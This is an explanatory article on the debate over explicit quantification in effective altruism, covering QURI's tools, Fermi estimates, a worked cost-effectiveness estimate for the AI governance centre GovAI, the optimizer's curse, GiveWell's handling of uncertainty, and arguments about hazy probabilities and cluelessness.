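# The debate over explicit quantification in effective altruism, and the role of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute

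## What an explicit estimate is, and why make one for a speculative cause

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, charities and researchers who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Reboot's *Who cares about the shrimp*, it emerged in the late 2000s and draws on utilitarian philosophers such as Peter Singer. Its best-known research organisation is GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health and poverty after estimating how much good each one does per dollar. Many effective altruists also fund work whose results nobody can measure, such as attempts to reduce the risk that advanced AI or an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity. They disagree about whether it makes sense to put numbers on the value of that work.

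The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small nonprofit that builds tools for producing such numbers. Ozzie Gooen started it in 2019, and Nuño Sempere did research there for a few years. QURI maintains Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, and wrote Squiggle. QURI's *Announcing Squiggle* (2022) describes Squiggle as "Guesstimate as a programming language". After about seven years, QURI announced that it would keep both running but stop new research and development. Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and remains president of QURI's board.

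People who propose quantifying other causes have GiveWell in mind as a model. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* (Sempere, February 2022) explains that GiveWell first evaluates each charity in units suited to its work, such as deaths from malaria averted or doublings of a poor person's consumption, and then converts the results to a common unit. At the rate Sempere cites, saving the life of a child under five counts for as much as doubling a year's consumption for 117 people. The work is expensive. GiveWell spent around $8.5 million in 2020 to direct hundreds of millions of dollars.

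GiveWell also has randomised trials to draw on, but funders of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) do not. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. These funders therefore have to get their numbers another way, usually from a Fermi estimate.

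### Fermi estimates and expected value

A Fermi estimate splits an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiplies them. The EA Forum's *Fermi estimate* (2021) describes the goal as an answer within about a factor of ten of the true value.

Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, works through a set of estimates from a class at a summer camp. One was of the number of people in the UK who had covid on a given day in August 2022. Sempere guessed between 0.1% and 5% of a population of 67 million, which gives 67,000 to 3.4 million. As a check, a second calculation worked backwards from reported deaths and gave 30,000 to 680,000. The UK's statistics office, which surveys random samples of the population, put the figure at 1.3 million, which is within the range of the first guess but well above the range from the check.

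Sempere's ranges contained the published figure for four of the six class questions checked. The worst miss was on the membership of the Chinese Communist Party, where the range stopped at 30 million and the true figure is close to 100 million. The ranges should contain the answer nine times in ten, so this is a slightly poor score, though six questions are too few to show much. Sempere thinks the technique is probably most useful when nobody can look up the answer, but a miss of this kind would then go unnoticed.

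Explicit quantification means writing down numbers for the inputs to a decision and calculating from them, instead of judging the whole by intuition. The quantity of interest is usually an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. A cost-effectiveness model divides the expected good of a project by its cost.

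### From single guesses to ranges

In Squiggle, a person can type "1 to 10" where a spreadsheet would take a single number. Squiggle treats this as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 1 to 10. Guesstimate's *Input types* likewise defines the endpoints of its own lognormal as the 5th and 95th percentiles. A lognormal is a distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Its values are never negative, and most are bunched towards the low end, with a long tail to the right, so it suits someone who might be wrong by a multiple and not just by a few units. For "1 to 10" the median is about 3.2, but the tail pulls the mean up to about 4.0.

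The software combines several such ranges by running a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value from each range, does the arithmetic, and repeats this thousands of times, so the output is also a distribution.

Using distributions instead of single guesses doesn't change the expected value if the factors are independent and each guess was already a good estimate of the mean, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But people asked for one number often give a typical value, which is below the mean in a distribution with a long upper tail. Distributions also matter when the question is how likely an outcome is, rather than what the mean is. Sempere's example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe that ought to hold many civilisations shows no sign of any. Multiplying best guesses gives a large expected number of civilisations, which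 creates the puzzle, but multiplying distributions, in the estimate Sempere cites, gives about a 40% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

Sempere also sketches a proof that splitting a problem up gives better answers than guessing directly. If *n* independent lognormal guesses each have a logarithm of mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the logarithm of their product has mean *nm* and standard deviation √*n* · *s*. The ratio of spread to mean is therefore *s* / (√*n* · *m*), which shrinks as *n* grows. The sketch has a gap because this ratio depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres adds a constant to every logarithm, which changes *m* but not *s*. Sempere defends the ratio as independent of the unit, which is true only when it is calculated from raw quantities.

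Splitting an estimate into quantities that are multiplied together can make it more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel. If four quantities are each typically off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of about four. If all the errors were in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of sixteen. Splitting helps in this example if the errors are independent and a direct guess at the whole would typically have been off by more than a factor of about four.

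### A worked example: GovAI

In September 2022, Sempere applied the method to GovAI, an AI governance research centre, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, had given GovAI $429,770 in 2018, when the centre was at the University of Oxford. The estimate covers one way GovAI might reduce existential risk: someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), the builder is DeepMind in Britain, and GovAI's influence there makes a good outcome more likely.

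Sempere did the calculation twice, first with single guesses and then with ranges. The means and recalculated products in the table are new, but they use Sempere's inputs, which are guesses from 2022 and not current forecasts.

| Input | Single guess | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25.1% |
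| If so, DeepMind is the builder | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.0% |
| GovAI's addition to the chance that it goes well | 5 points (50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| **Risk reduction, recalculated** | **0.16%** | | **0.05%** |
| **Risk reduction, as published** | **0.081%** | | **0.52%** |

Neither published answer follows from its inputs. Multiplying the single guesses, 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, gives 0.00162, or 0.16%. Also multiplying by the initial 50% chance of things going well gives the published 0.081%. That extra step is a mistake, because the 0.05 is already the change in the final probability, from 50% to 55%.

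When the inputs are ranges, the code cuts each distribution off at 0 and 1, since the inputs are probabilities. The means of the truncated distributions multiply to about 0.05%. Sempere reports 0.52%, ten times as much, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. A few lines later, Sempere gives the figure as 0.72% without explaining the change. The EA Forum copy of the post has the same three numbers.

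The slip also reversed the comparison between the ranges and the single guesses. Sempere observed that the ranges gave an answer around six times higher, and added that nobody should be surprised to see such estimates vary by an order of magnitude. An analyst who expects that much variation has little reason to look for a tenfold error. On the corrected figures, the ranges give an answer about three times lower. A lower answer is what we should expect, because Sempere had become more pessimistic while writing the ranges, above all about GovAI's own effect, where the mean is roughly half the original five points.

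Still, anyone with a calculator can find these mistakes, because Sempere wrote down the inputs. If Sempere had written only that GovAI seemed an outstanding opportunity, readers would have had no calculation to check. Showing the model also let a commenter on the Forum say precisely what seemed wrong with it. The commenter thought the result was too optimistic and objected that the calculation left out field-building (drawing new people into the subject), which the commenter took to be GovAI's main effect. This objection concerns structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a model has the right form, and correcting the arithmetic would not answer it. The model is also limited by its use of a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero and so rules out the possibility that GovAI did any harm.

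The corrections don't change the conclusion, because the estimated value is large enough relative to the grant to absorb an error of a factor of ten. To convert risk into money, Sempere used a price of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), taken from Linch Zhang's *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* (2021). At 0.72%, this makes GovAI's work worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At the corrected 0.05%, it is worth about $0.5 billion to $5 billion, which is still more than a thousand times the 2018 grant. Even at the bottom of Zhang's range, a grant of that size would break even by removing 0.0043 of a basis point.

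The estimate depends heavily on the price, though. Zhang extrapolated it from one unnamed project that people had come round to funding, then adjusted for the money the movement might have in future. Other people's answers to the same question clustered around $1 billion, according to *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*, and one reading of an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put the figure at $20 billion. Higher prices only make GovAI look better, because they mean a funder should pay more for the same reduction in risk.

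However, Zhang's $100 million figure applied only to projects with "resilient" estimates of their effect, and Zhang told a commenter that this qualifier mattered a lot. Sempere introduced the GovAI inputs as "some very quick numbers", and thought a better estimate of the crucial five points could range from under half a point to more than five. On 21 September 2022, nine days after Sempere's post, Zhang added a note calling the prices off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and worried that too many later decisions would rely on them.

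The ranges suggest how fragile the mean is. Ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1, which matter little here, the median is about 0.011% and the 90% interval is roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%. Fewer than one in five draws are above the mean, and those draws contribute about four-fifths of it.

### The case for writing the numbers down

The argument for making such an uncertain estimate starts with the fact that a donor with a fixed sum has to choose. Giving it to GovAI means not giving it to a malaria charity, so the donor has ranked the two even without using numbers. Sempere complains that in practice people who want to support speculative causes pick organisations based on status, personal networks or expert opinion.

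The philosopher Richard Chappell goes further, arguing in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024) that refusals to quantify often hide a decision to count some interests for nothing. The example is the Shrimp Welfare Project, to which Chappell gave $1,000 based on an estimate that each dollar averts about 500 hours of severe suffering. Many people would say that nobody can measure a shrimp's suffering against a person's. If they then give only to charities for people, they have in effect valued the shrimp at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than a rough guess.

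The argument from trade-offs is strong against someone who drops a consideration because it is hard to measure, but weaker against a grantmaker who weighs everything without writing down figures. Chappell replies that intuition in practice follows emotional appeal, so people neglect interests that lack it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how people behave, and the argument from trade-offs does not establish it.

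Commenters on Chappell's post raised a different objection. One wrote that some quantified analyses are hunches with a number attached, and that it is sensible to prefer a cause whose estimate rests on reviews of randomised trials to one whose estimate somebody more or less made up. Naive expected value ignores this difference and counts ten expected lives the same however weak the evidence. Chappell agreed that discounting a weakly supported estimate is reasonable, and said that the post was aimed only at people who think different values cannot be put in numbers even in principle. The remaining disagreement is then about the size of the discount, which could decide whether something like GovAI looks better than a cause with stronger evidence.

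Another commenter argued that explicit numbers and gut feeling are not the only options. A person might conclude that the net effect of an action on the whole future is unknown, suspend judgment about it, and act for other reasons, such as moral views that do not depend on adding up all the consequences. This is consistent with the argument that choices are unavoidable, because a person can choose on some basis other than estimated impact.

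Another reason to quantify is that it helps people see where they disagree. Two funders who differ about GovAI can compare inputs and may find that they agree about AGI and DeepMind and disagree only about the five points. Verbal arguments obscure the source of a disagreement, and they can also obscure bias. In *.01% Fund*, Zhang (2022) proposed a fund that would require numerical estimates of risk reduction. In response to the worry that the highest estimates would be inflated (the "optimizer's curse"), Zhang argued that verbal cases for grants suffer from the same inflation, only less visibly. When asked in the comments for figures on existing projects, Zhang had no effectiveness model ready for any of them.

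The standard that an estimate has to meet is, on this view, quite low. Expected value calculations need not be perfect, Sempere writes: "they just have to be better than the alternative", meaning whatever people would have done without them. Sempere proposes to get there in five steps:

1. Create narrow units for particular kinds of work. The model is the micro-covid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, which people used to compare everyday activities. Units that add up are best, because one can sum them and divide by cost.
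2. Evaluate projects in those units, with explicit ranges.
3. Find conversion factors from narrow units to general ones, such as years of healthy life or percentage points of existential risk.
4. Settle the large questions on which comparisons between causes depend, or at least put numbers on them. How much does an animal's suffering count against a person's? How heavily should one discount the future?
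5. Do many more evaluations, more cheaply, with more researchers, crowds of forecasters and software.

Sempere wants the narrow units to capture uncertainty about how much a project achieves, and the conversion factors to capture uncertainty about how much that achievement is worth. The GovAI estimate fits this scheme, with basis points measuring the achievement and Zhang's price as the conversion factor. A critic can dispute either while accepting the other.

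Each conversion widens the ranges. Sempere argues that one option can still be clearly better than another even when both are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In a footnote, Sempere guesses that someone who has studied two projects closely will more often be 70% to 85% confident about which is better than close to 50%. This guess is based on forecasting experience rather than a test on charities, and the whole case depends on it. If it is wrong, the ranking of projects will be mostly noise, and the top project will tend to be the one whose evaluator overestimated it the most.

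## Why the best-looking option disappoints: the optimizer's curse

A funder who ranks projects by noisy estimates and picks the top one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero, because projects reach the top partly by being good and partly by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

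The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three is below zero only when all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

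The general proof is short. Write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for a true value, and let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. As Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out:

V_A − μ_A ≥ V_A − μ_B ≥ V_B − μ_B

The left-hand step holds because B is truly at least as good as A, and the right-hand step holds because A's estimate is at least as high as B's. The expression on the far right is the error in the estimate of B, which is zero on average. So the average overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative. The proof doesn't assume bell curves or independent errors.

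Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally valuable. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. With values of −3, 0 and 3, it is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for these two cases, but a reader found an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, which showed that disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the true values move further apart.

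Errors that the options share do less damage. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the analyst will pick it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the errors average out to zero. Two AI governance grants might depend on the same forecast of when AGI arrives, as Sempere's estimate for GovAI did. A mistake in that forecast would barely affect the choice between them, but it could change the choice between either grant and a malaria charity.

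### Overestimating the winner and picking the wrong one

A funder can overestimate the winner and still choose well, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A donor giving $1,000 to one of three equally well-studied charities should still pick the one with the highest estimate. The overestimate matters when a funder compares the winner with something outside the ranking, such as a minimum standard for grants or the option of saving the money for later.

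The problem is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Noisy estimates spread out further in both directions, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and the funder may pick the wrong project. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that the most extreme performers can be worse than less extreme ones. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early luck can overwhelm merit.

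Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the analyst expected before seeing the estimate. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_V / σ_μ)²)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate, and σ_μ is the standard deviation of the true values among projects of that kind. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the errors are as large as the real differences, α is one half.

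Suppose that projects save an average of zero lives per million dollars, with a σ_μ of 100. A grounded project has an estimate of 200 lives and an error of 50. Its α is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its adjusted estimate is 160. A speculative project has an estimate of 500 and an error of 200. Its α is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so its adjusted estimate is 100. The speculative project's original estimate was two and a half times as high as the grounded project's, but its estimate after shrinkage is lower.

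With lognormal distributions, the same formula applies to the logarithms, and the shrunken estimate is now a median. For example, a project might be estimated to be 100 times better than a typical one. If the errors are as wide as the true spread on the logarithmic scale, the estimate shrinks to 10 times better. If the errors are twice as wide, it shrinks to about 2.5 times better.

### A simulation with grounded and speculative charities

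*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, simulates this problem for a charity evaluator. The true effects of 30 imaginary charities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator overestimated its top-ranked charity by a median of about 50 lives, or roughly 25% of the charity's true value. It still picked the best charity slightly more than half the time.

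In another version, titotal made half of the charities speculative by giving them errors four times as large, while drawing their true effects from the same distribution as before. The top-ranked charity was speculative 93% of the time, and usually this was the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

The formula explains why. For the best-looking of 15 grounded charities, the estimate averages about 194 lives and the true effect about 155. For the best-looking of 15 speculative charities, the estimate averages about 388 lives and the true effect about 78. When titotal applied the shrinkage formula, the evaluator chose a grounded charity in 90% of runs and chose correctly in 75%.

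This result depends on the assumption that the true effects of speculative charities vary no more than those of grounded ones. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of about 150 instead of 100, the best-looking speculative charity would be as good on average as the best-looking grounded one. Many people who fund work on existential risk would reject the assumption, because they believe the best projects there do far more good than the best health charities. titotal says the model doesn't prove that grounded causes are better, and that the outcome depends on the ratio of error to true spread, not on error alone. The curse is also worse when the errors have a long tail, and milder when the true effects do.

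Bad assumptions and arithmetic mistakes have the same effect as unlucky trials. For example, the mistake that multiplied Sempere's GovAI estimate by ten would have moved GovAI up any ranking that included it.

When titotal posted the piece on the EA Forum, a commenter from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) agreed that the curse is an issue there too. The commenter called it one of many reasons to favour worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget between causes that look best under different moral and empirical assumptions. Diversification limits how much money is spent because of any one inflated estimate, but it doesn't correct the estimates, so the problem recurs within each share of the budget.

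### Where the prior comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had made a similar argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who rank charities by a rough estimate of expected value and ignore how reliable the estimate is. One example he gave of this reasoning was the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

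Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70. But BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten instead of one or 100, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

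Choosing a prior is harder for charities, because nobody has a list of their true scores to average. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, from health charities, or from everything people do to help others. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the result can depend on the assumed spread. Barry started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this figure described the top 5% of charities treating it. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500.

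Karnofsky concluded that an estimate always needs a Bayesian adjustment but that people can rarely make it with an explicit formula. A gut judgment draws on far more experience than anyone can write down, so formalising the prior may make it less accurate. He admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants, but he still preferred to state an intuition openly and let other people challenge it.

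Karnofsky also warned that discounts that look cautious can be much too small. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. If the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim implies a value of *X* with an error of the same size, the adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), which gets smaller as the claim gets bigger. A 99.99% discount would reduce a claim of one million to 100, while the formula reduces it to about 0.000001.

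The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that estimates do need adjusting towards a prior, but that bell curves are the wrong distributions for a case like the mugging. A prior with a heavier tail would give extreme claims more weight, so the result cannot settle whether to dismiss a large claim about existential risk. Ord also thought that Karnofsky had conflated the goal of maximising expected value with the use of bad estimates to pursue it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had worked out the post's mathematics and defended it. In his reading, expected value is fine as a goal, but explicit calculations of it are usually too hard to get right, and heuristics tend to be more reliable.

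Chris Smith, who was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of two and a half years as an analyst there, doubted even the informal adjustment. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of what each project achieved. Funders of speculative causes have no such data from which to build a prior, yet the curse is strongest for them because their estimates are the noisiest. Luke Muehlhauser had called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Chris Smith calls it a "wrong-way reduction", a term borrowed from the writer David Chapman for a simple solution that requires something we don't have.

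Chris Smith also objects to Karnofsky calling a gut judgment Bayesian. He argues that someone who has a prior can draw it, however poorly justified it is, and then do the calculation. If they can't draw it, they are doing ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian suggests a mathematical method that doesn't exist. This seems right as a criticism of the label, but it leaves open whether a prior drawn without data is better than none.

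### Does the curse count against using numbers?

The curse alone gives no reason to prefer intuition. Funders who go by intuition are subject to it too, as Zhang argued when proposing the .01% Fund. Chris Smith likewise says the problem can arise without any formal model, though he suggests that informal thinking may be less affected if it approaches an opportunity from several perspectives. titotal expects gut feeling to make the problem worse, because it adds another source of error.

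A calculation does have the advantage that a funder can shrink its result. The formula needs an estimate and the size of its error, and a funder can read both from the distribution that a tool like Squiggle gives. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* mentions explicit Bayesian adjustment as one potential use of putting a distribution on every input. But those distributions only help with σ_V. Someone still has to supply σ_μ, and the spread of estimates doesn't reveal it directly, because that spread mixes real differences with errors.

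Another reply is that shrinkage often leaves the ranking unchanged. This is correct when all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, because each then moves the same fraction of its distance towards the same mean. It may be roughly true when a funder compares ten AI safety grants that the same person evaluated in the same way. It is not true when someone compares those grants with malaria nets, and effective altruists want numbers largely for such comparisons.

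What about stating a subjective prior and accepting that it is a guess? Smith and Winkler's method removes the expected disappointment only if the prior matches reality. In the earlier example, the choice between the two projects depends on σ_μ, here assumed to be the same for both:

| Assumed spread of true values (σ_μ) | Grounded project (estimate 200, error 50) | Speculative project (estimate 500, error 200) |
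|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 100 |
| 150 | 180 | 180 |
| 200 | 188 | 250 |

Two people who agree on both estimates and both errors could therefore choose different projects, because one thinks the spread is 100 and the other thinks it is 200. Without data, neither can show that the other is wrong, and Chris Smith is right that the formula doesn't remove this serious limitation. But using the raw estimates of 200 and 500 instead of choosing a prior amounts to assuming that σ_μ is infinite, which is surely a worse guess than any number in the table. A rough, openly stated prior is therefore worth using by Sempere's standard, which only requires a calculation to be better than the alternative.

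### Two remedies at GiveWell

GiveWell has had to decide how to handle the curse. Noah Haber, one of the winners of a contest GiveWell launched in 2022 for criticism of its work, argued that programmes with noisy evidence get over its funding bar by luck. Haber proposed putting probability distributions on the key inputs, running Monte Carlo simulations, and basing decisions on a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th, instead of the best guess.

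The rule is simple and needs no prior, but it is a poor substitute for one. In the running example, the 20th percentile is about 158 lives for the grounded estimate and about 332 for the speculative one, so the speculative project still wins. A percentile does not reflect how implausible an estimate of 500 is when most projects do far less. GovAI would also pass easily. The 20th percentile of its corrected risk reduction is about 0.0024%, which is worth around $24 million at Zhang's lowest price, more than fifty times the grant.

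GiveWell rejected the proposal for a different reason. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, it explained that its inputs already include sceptical adjustments, so penalising the final estimate as well would count the same doubts twice and push estimates away from what its staff believe. It prefers to adjust individual inputs because people have better intuitions about, for example, how much deworming could plausibly affect income than about how cost-effective a whole deworming programme could plausibly be.

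A long-run follow-up of one randomised trial found that treating children for worms raised their income as adults by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, a 1.3% rise in income, because nobody has replicated the result and the trial found much weaker effects on things that might have explained it, such as years of schooling. In the shrinkage formula with a prior mean of zero, a factor of 13% implies errors about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. GiveWell makes little or no adjustment to the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine, since it comes from a review of several well-conducted trials with consistent results.

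GiveWell also found places where it had not been sceptical enough. To allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had cut the estimated effectiveness of bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It had based these cuts on averages of very noisy tests, and thought they might have steered money away from Chad by mistake. It planned to use smoother estimates, for example by shrinking each country's figure towards a regional average, which serves as the prior.

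titotal was not fully convinced, and suspected that GiveWell still considers each programme separately and ignores the effect of selecting the best ones. In theory, selection needs no separate correction. If every adjusted estimate is a correct posterior mean (the average after combining the evidence with an accurate prior), picking the highest causes no disappointment on average, however many programmes there are. So GiveWell's defence depends on whether its adjustments are about the right size. GiveWell says that it doesn't know, because it never observes the true effect of deworming on income and so cannot check whether 13% is nearer the truth than 100%. For the same reason, it doesn't expect ever to learn whether Haber's method would have been better.

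Funders of speculative causes can copy this approach only in part. GiveWell starts from a measured effect and publishes the discount, so a reader who thinks 13% is too harsh can substitute 30%. Sempere's range for GovAI's effect was not based on a measurement. The range may already allow for how little most research centres achieve. If it does, shrinking it would count the same doubt twice, but readers cannot tell from the numbers whether it does.

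## When the model or its inputs cannot be trusted

Shrinkage corrects for errors in an estimate, but a model can also leave out something important. A funder might consider a grant for research on making AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Its model gives the research a 30% chance of success and assumes that success would reduce existential risk by 3 basis points, so the expected reduction is 0.9 basis points. But AI systems that follow instructions are also better products, so the research might attract investment and speed up AI development. If there is a 10% chance of this, and it would raise the risk by 12 basis points, the expected increase is 1.2 basis points and the grant is harmful on balance. Doubt about whether the model should include this effect is structural uncertainty, whereas doubt about whether the 30% should be 10% or 50% is parameter uncertainty.

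A Monte Carlo simulation would not reveal the problem. If the funder replaced the 30% with a range and ran the original model a million times, every result would still be positive. As GiveWell points out, the output is "entirely determined by whatever parameters we've decided to model", so if a model omits a major effect, its distribution is as misleading as its single best guess.

GiveWell's simplified model of a bed net campaign in Uganda estimates that the nets are 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27. One line adds 38% for benefits and downsides that the rest of the model leaves out. Another subtracts 33%, mainly because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway. Such adjustments can only account for omissions that somebody has thought of. GiveWell therefore also asks questions outside the model, such as whether experts it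 trusts are excited about a programme and whether the charity has a good track record. None of the decision-makers it consulted in finance and philanthropy would ever rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell says it has no settled view on how much weight these outside considerations should get.

### Hazy probabilities

A model with the right structure still needs inputs, and Chris Smith doubts that people can supply meaningful ones for speculative causes. He describes trying to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then considers 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He calls guesses like this "hazy probabilities". He trusts the 50% for a coin toss partly because he has seen many coin tosses, but an atheist who puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2% probably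 can't explain why it isn't 4% or 0.5%.

The compromise is also the wrong average to use in an expected value. If 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible, the average probability is about 1 in 200, five times the compromise. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1 in 100 guess, so the result depends on whether that guess was sensible, which Smith cannot tell.

Smith thinks the claim that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities is a wrong-way reduction. Nate Soares, then the head of an AI safety research institute, had written that people must turn all their uncertainty into a probability in order to act. Smith disagrees because he can decide what to do without probabilities. He also warns against using a model outside the range where people have tested it, and borrows an example from the mathematician John D. Cook. If a drug's effect rises in a straight line between 10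 and 100 milligrams, it is not sensible to assume that the line continues up to a kilogram.

A commenter on the EA Forum replied that Bayesians do not treat hazy probabilities like the odds of a coin, because the two differ in robustness, meaning how little new evidence changes them. For example, someone might have seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of one coin and know nothing about a second coin, which could be bent. They would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. But if each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, their estimate rises to only about 50.5% for the first coin and to about 92% for the second (assuming they started out considering every degree of bias equally likely for the second coin).

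Smith agreed that robustness was roughly the right idea but thought it might be impossible to quantify reliably. The commenter suggested describing how one's estimate might change after, say, a week of research. That would help a funder decide what to investigate but not what to choose today, because a bet on the next toss has the same expected value for either coin.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

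Karnofsky wanted uncertain claims to have less influence on the decision itself. He uses the term sequence thinking for breaking a question into steps, making a best guess at each one, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Sempere's GovAI estimate is an example. Cluster thinking considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of the uncertain ones, however extreme their conclusions. GiveWell prefers cluster thinking because it handles unknown unknowns better, and finds that expert opinion often predicts where arguments GiveWell hasn't yet considered will lead. Smith also recommends using several models, since one may account for something another leaves out.

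However, using several models doesn't limit the influence of an extreme one if the funder averages their results and maximises expected value. Suppose a malaria charity saves 200 lives per million dollars according to every model. A million-dollar AI grant saves 10 lives according to a model to which the funder gives 99% of the weight, and a million lives according to a model with the other 1%. The grant's average is about 10,010 lives, fifty times the charity's. The charity would have the higher average only if the funder cut the extreme model's weight below about 0.02%, and few people can say whether such an uncertain probability should be 1% or 0.02%.

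A real cap would have to work differently. The funder could count each model as a vote for the option it favors. The charity would then win by 99 to 1, even if the extreme model implied a billion lives instead of a million. Ignoring stakes like this is often foolish. By the same rule, nobody would buy a smoke alarm, because their house probably won't catch fire. Karnofsky can reply that he would cap only uncertain perspectives, and that the risk of a house fire is well known. That distinction seems fair, but the funder must still judge which perspectives are uncertain and how low to set the cap.

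Voting also depends on how the funder counts perspectives, since splitting one view into two gives it an extra vote. It doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either because, as another commenter on Smith's essay noted, an option can look good under most models partly by luck. A funder who chooses such options should still expect some disappointment. Shrinking the million-life estimate before averaging would be more principled than capping it, but it requires a prior.

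### Are we unaware of too much to estimate anything?

Cluster thinking assumes that a funder can at least tell what each perspective recommends. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that even this is too optimistic for anyone who cares impartially about all the consequences of an action, including those in the far future. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
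2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding really is that coarse, because there are outcomes we have never thought of and others we can describe only vaguely, such as "misaligned AIs take over".

It follows that we are never justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

DiGiovanni would represent the value of an AI safety grant as an interval, say from −100 to 120. The interval means that our evidence doesn't single out any number, not that the true expected value lies somewhere inside it and more thought would locate it. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 would not settle whether the grant is better than doing nothing, though any improvement would settle it if the two were exactly equal in value.

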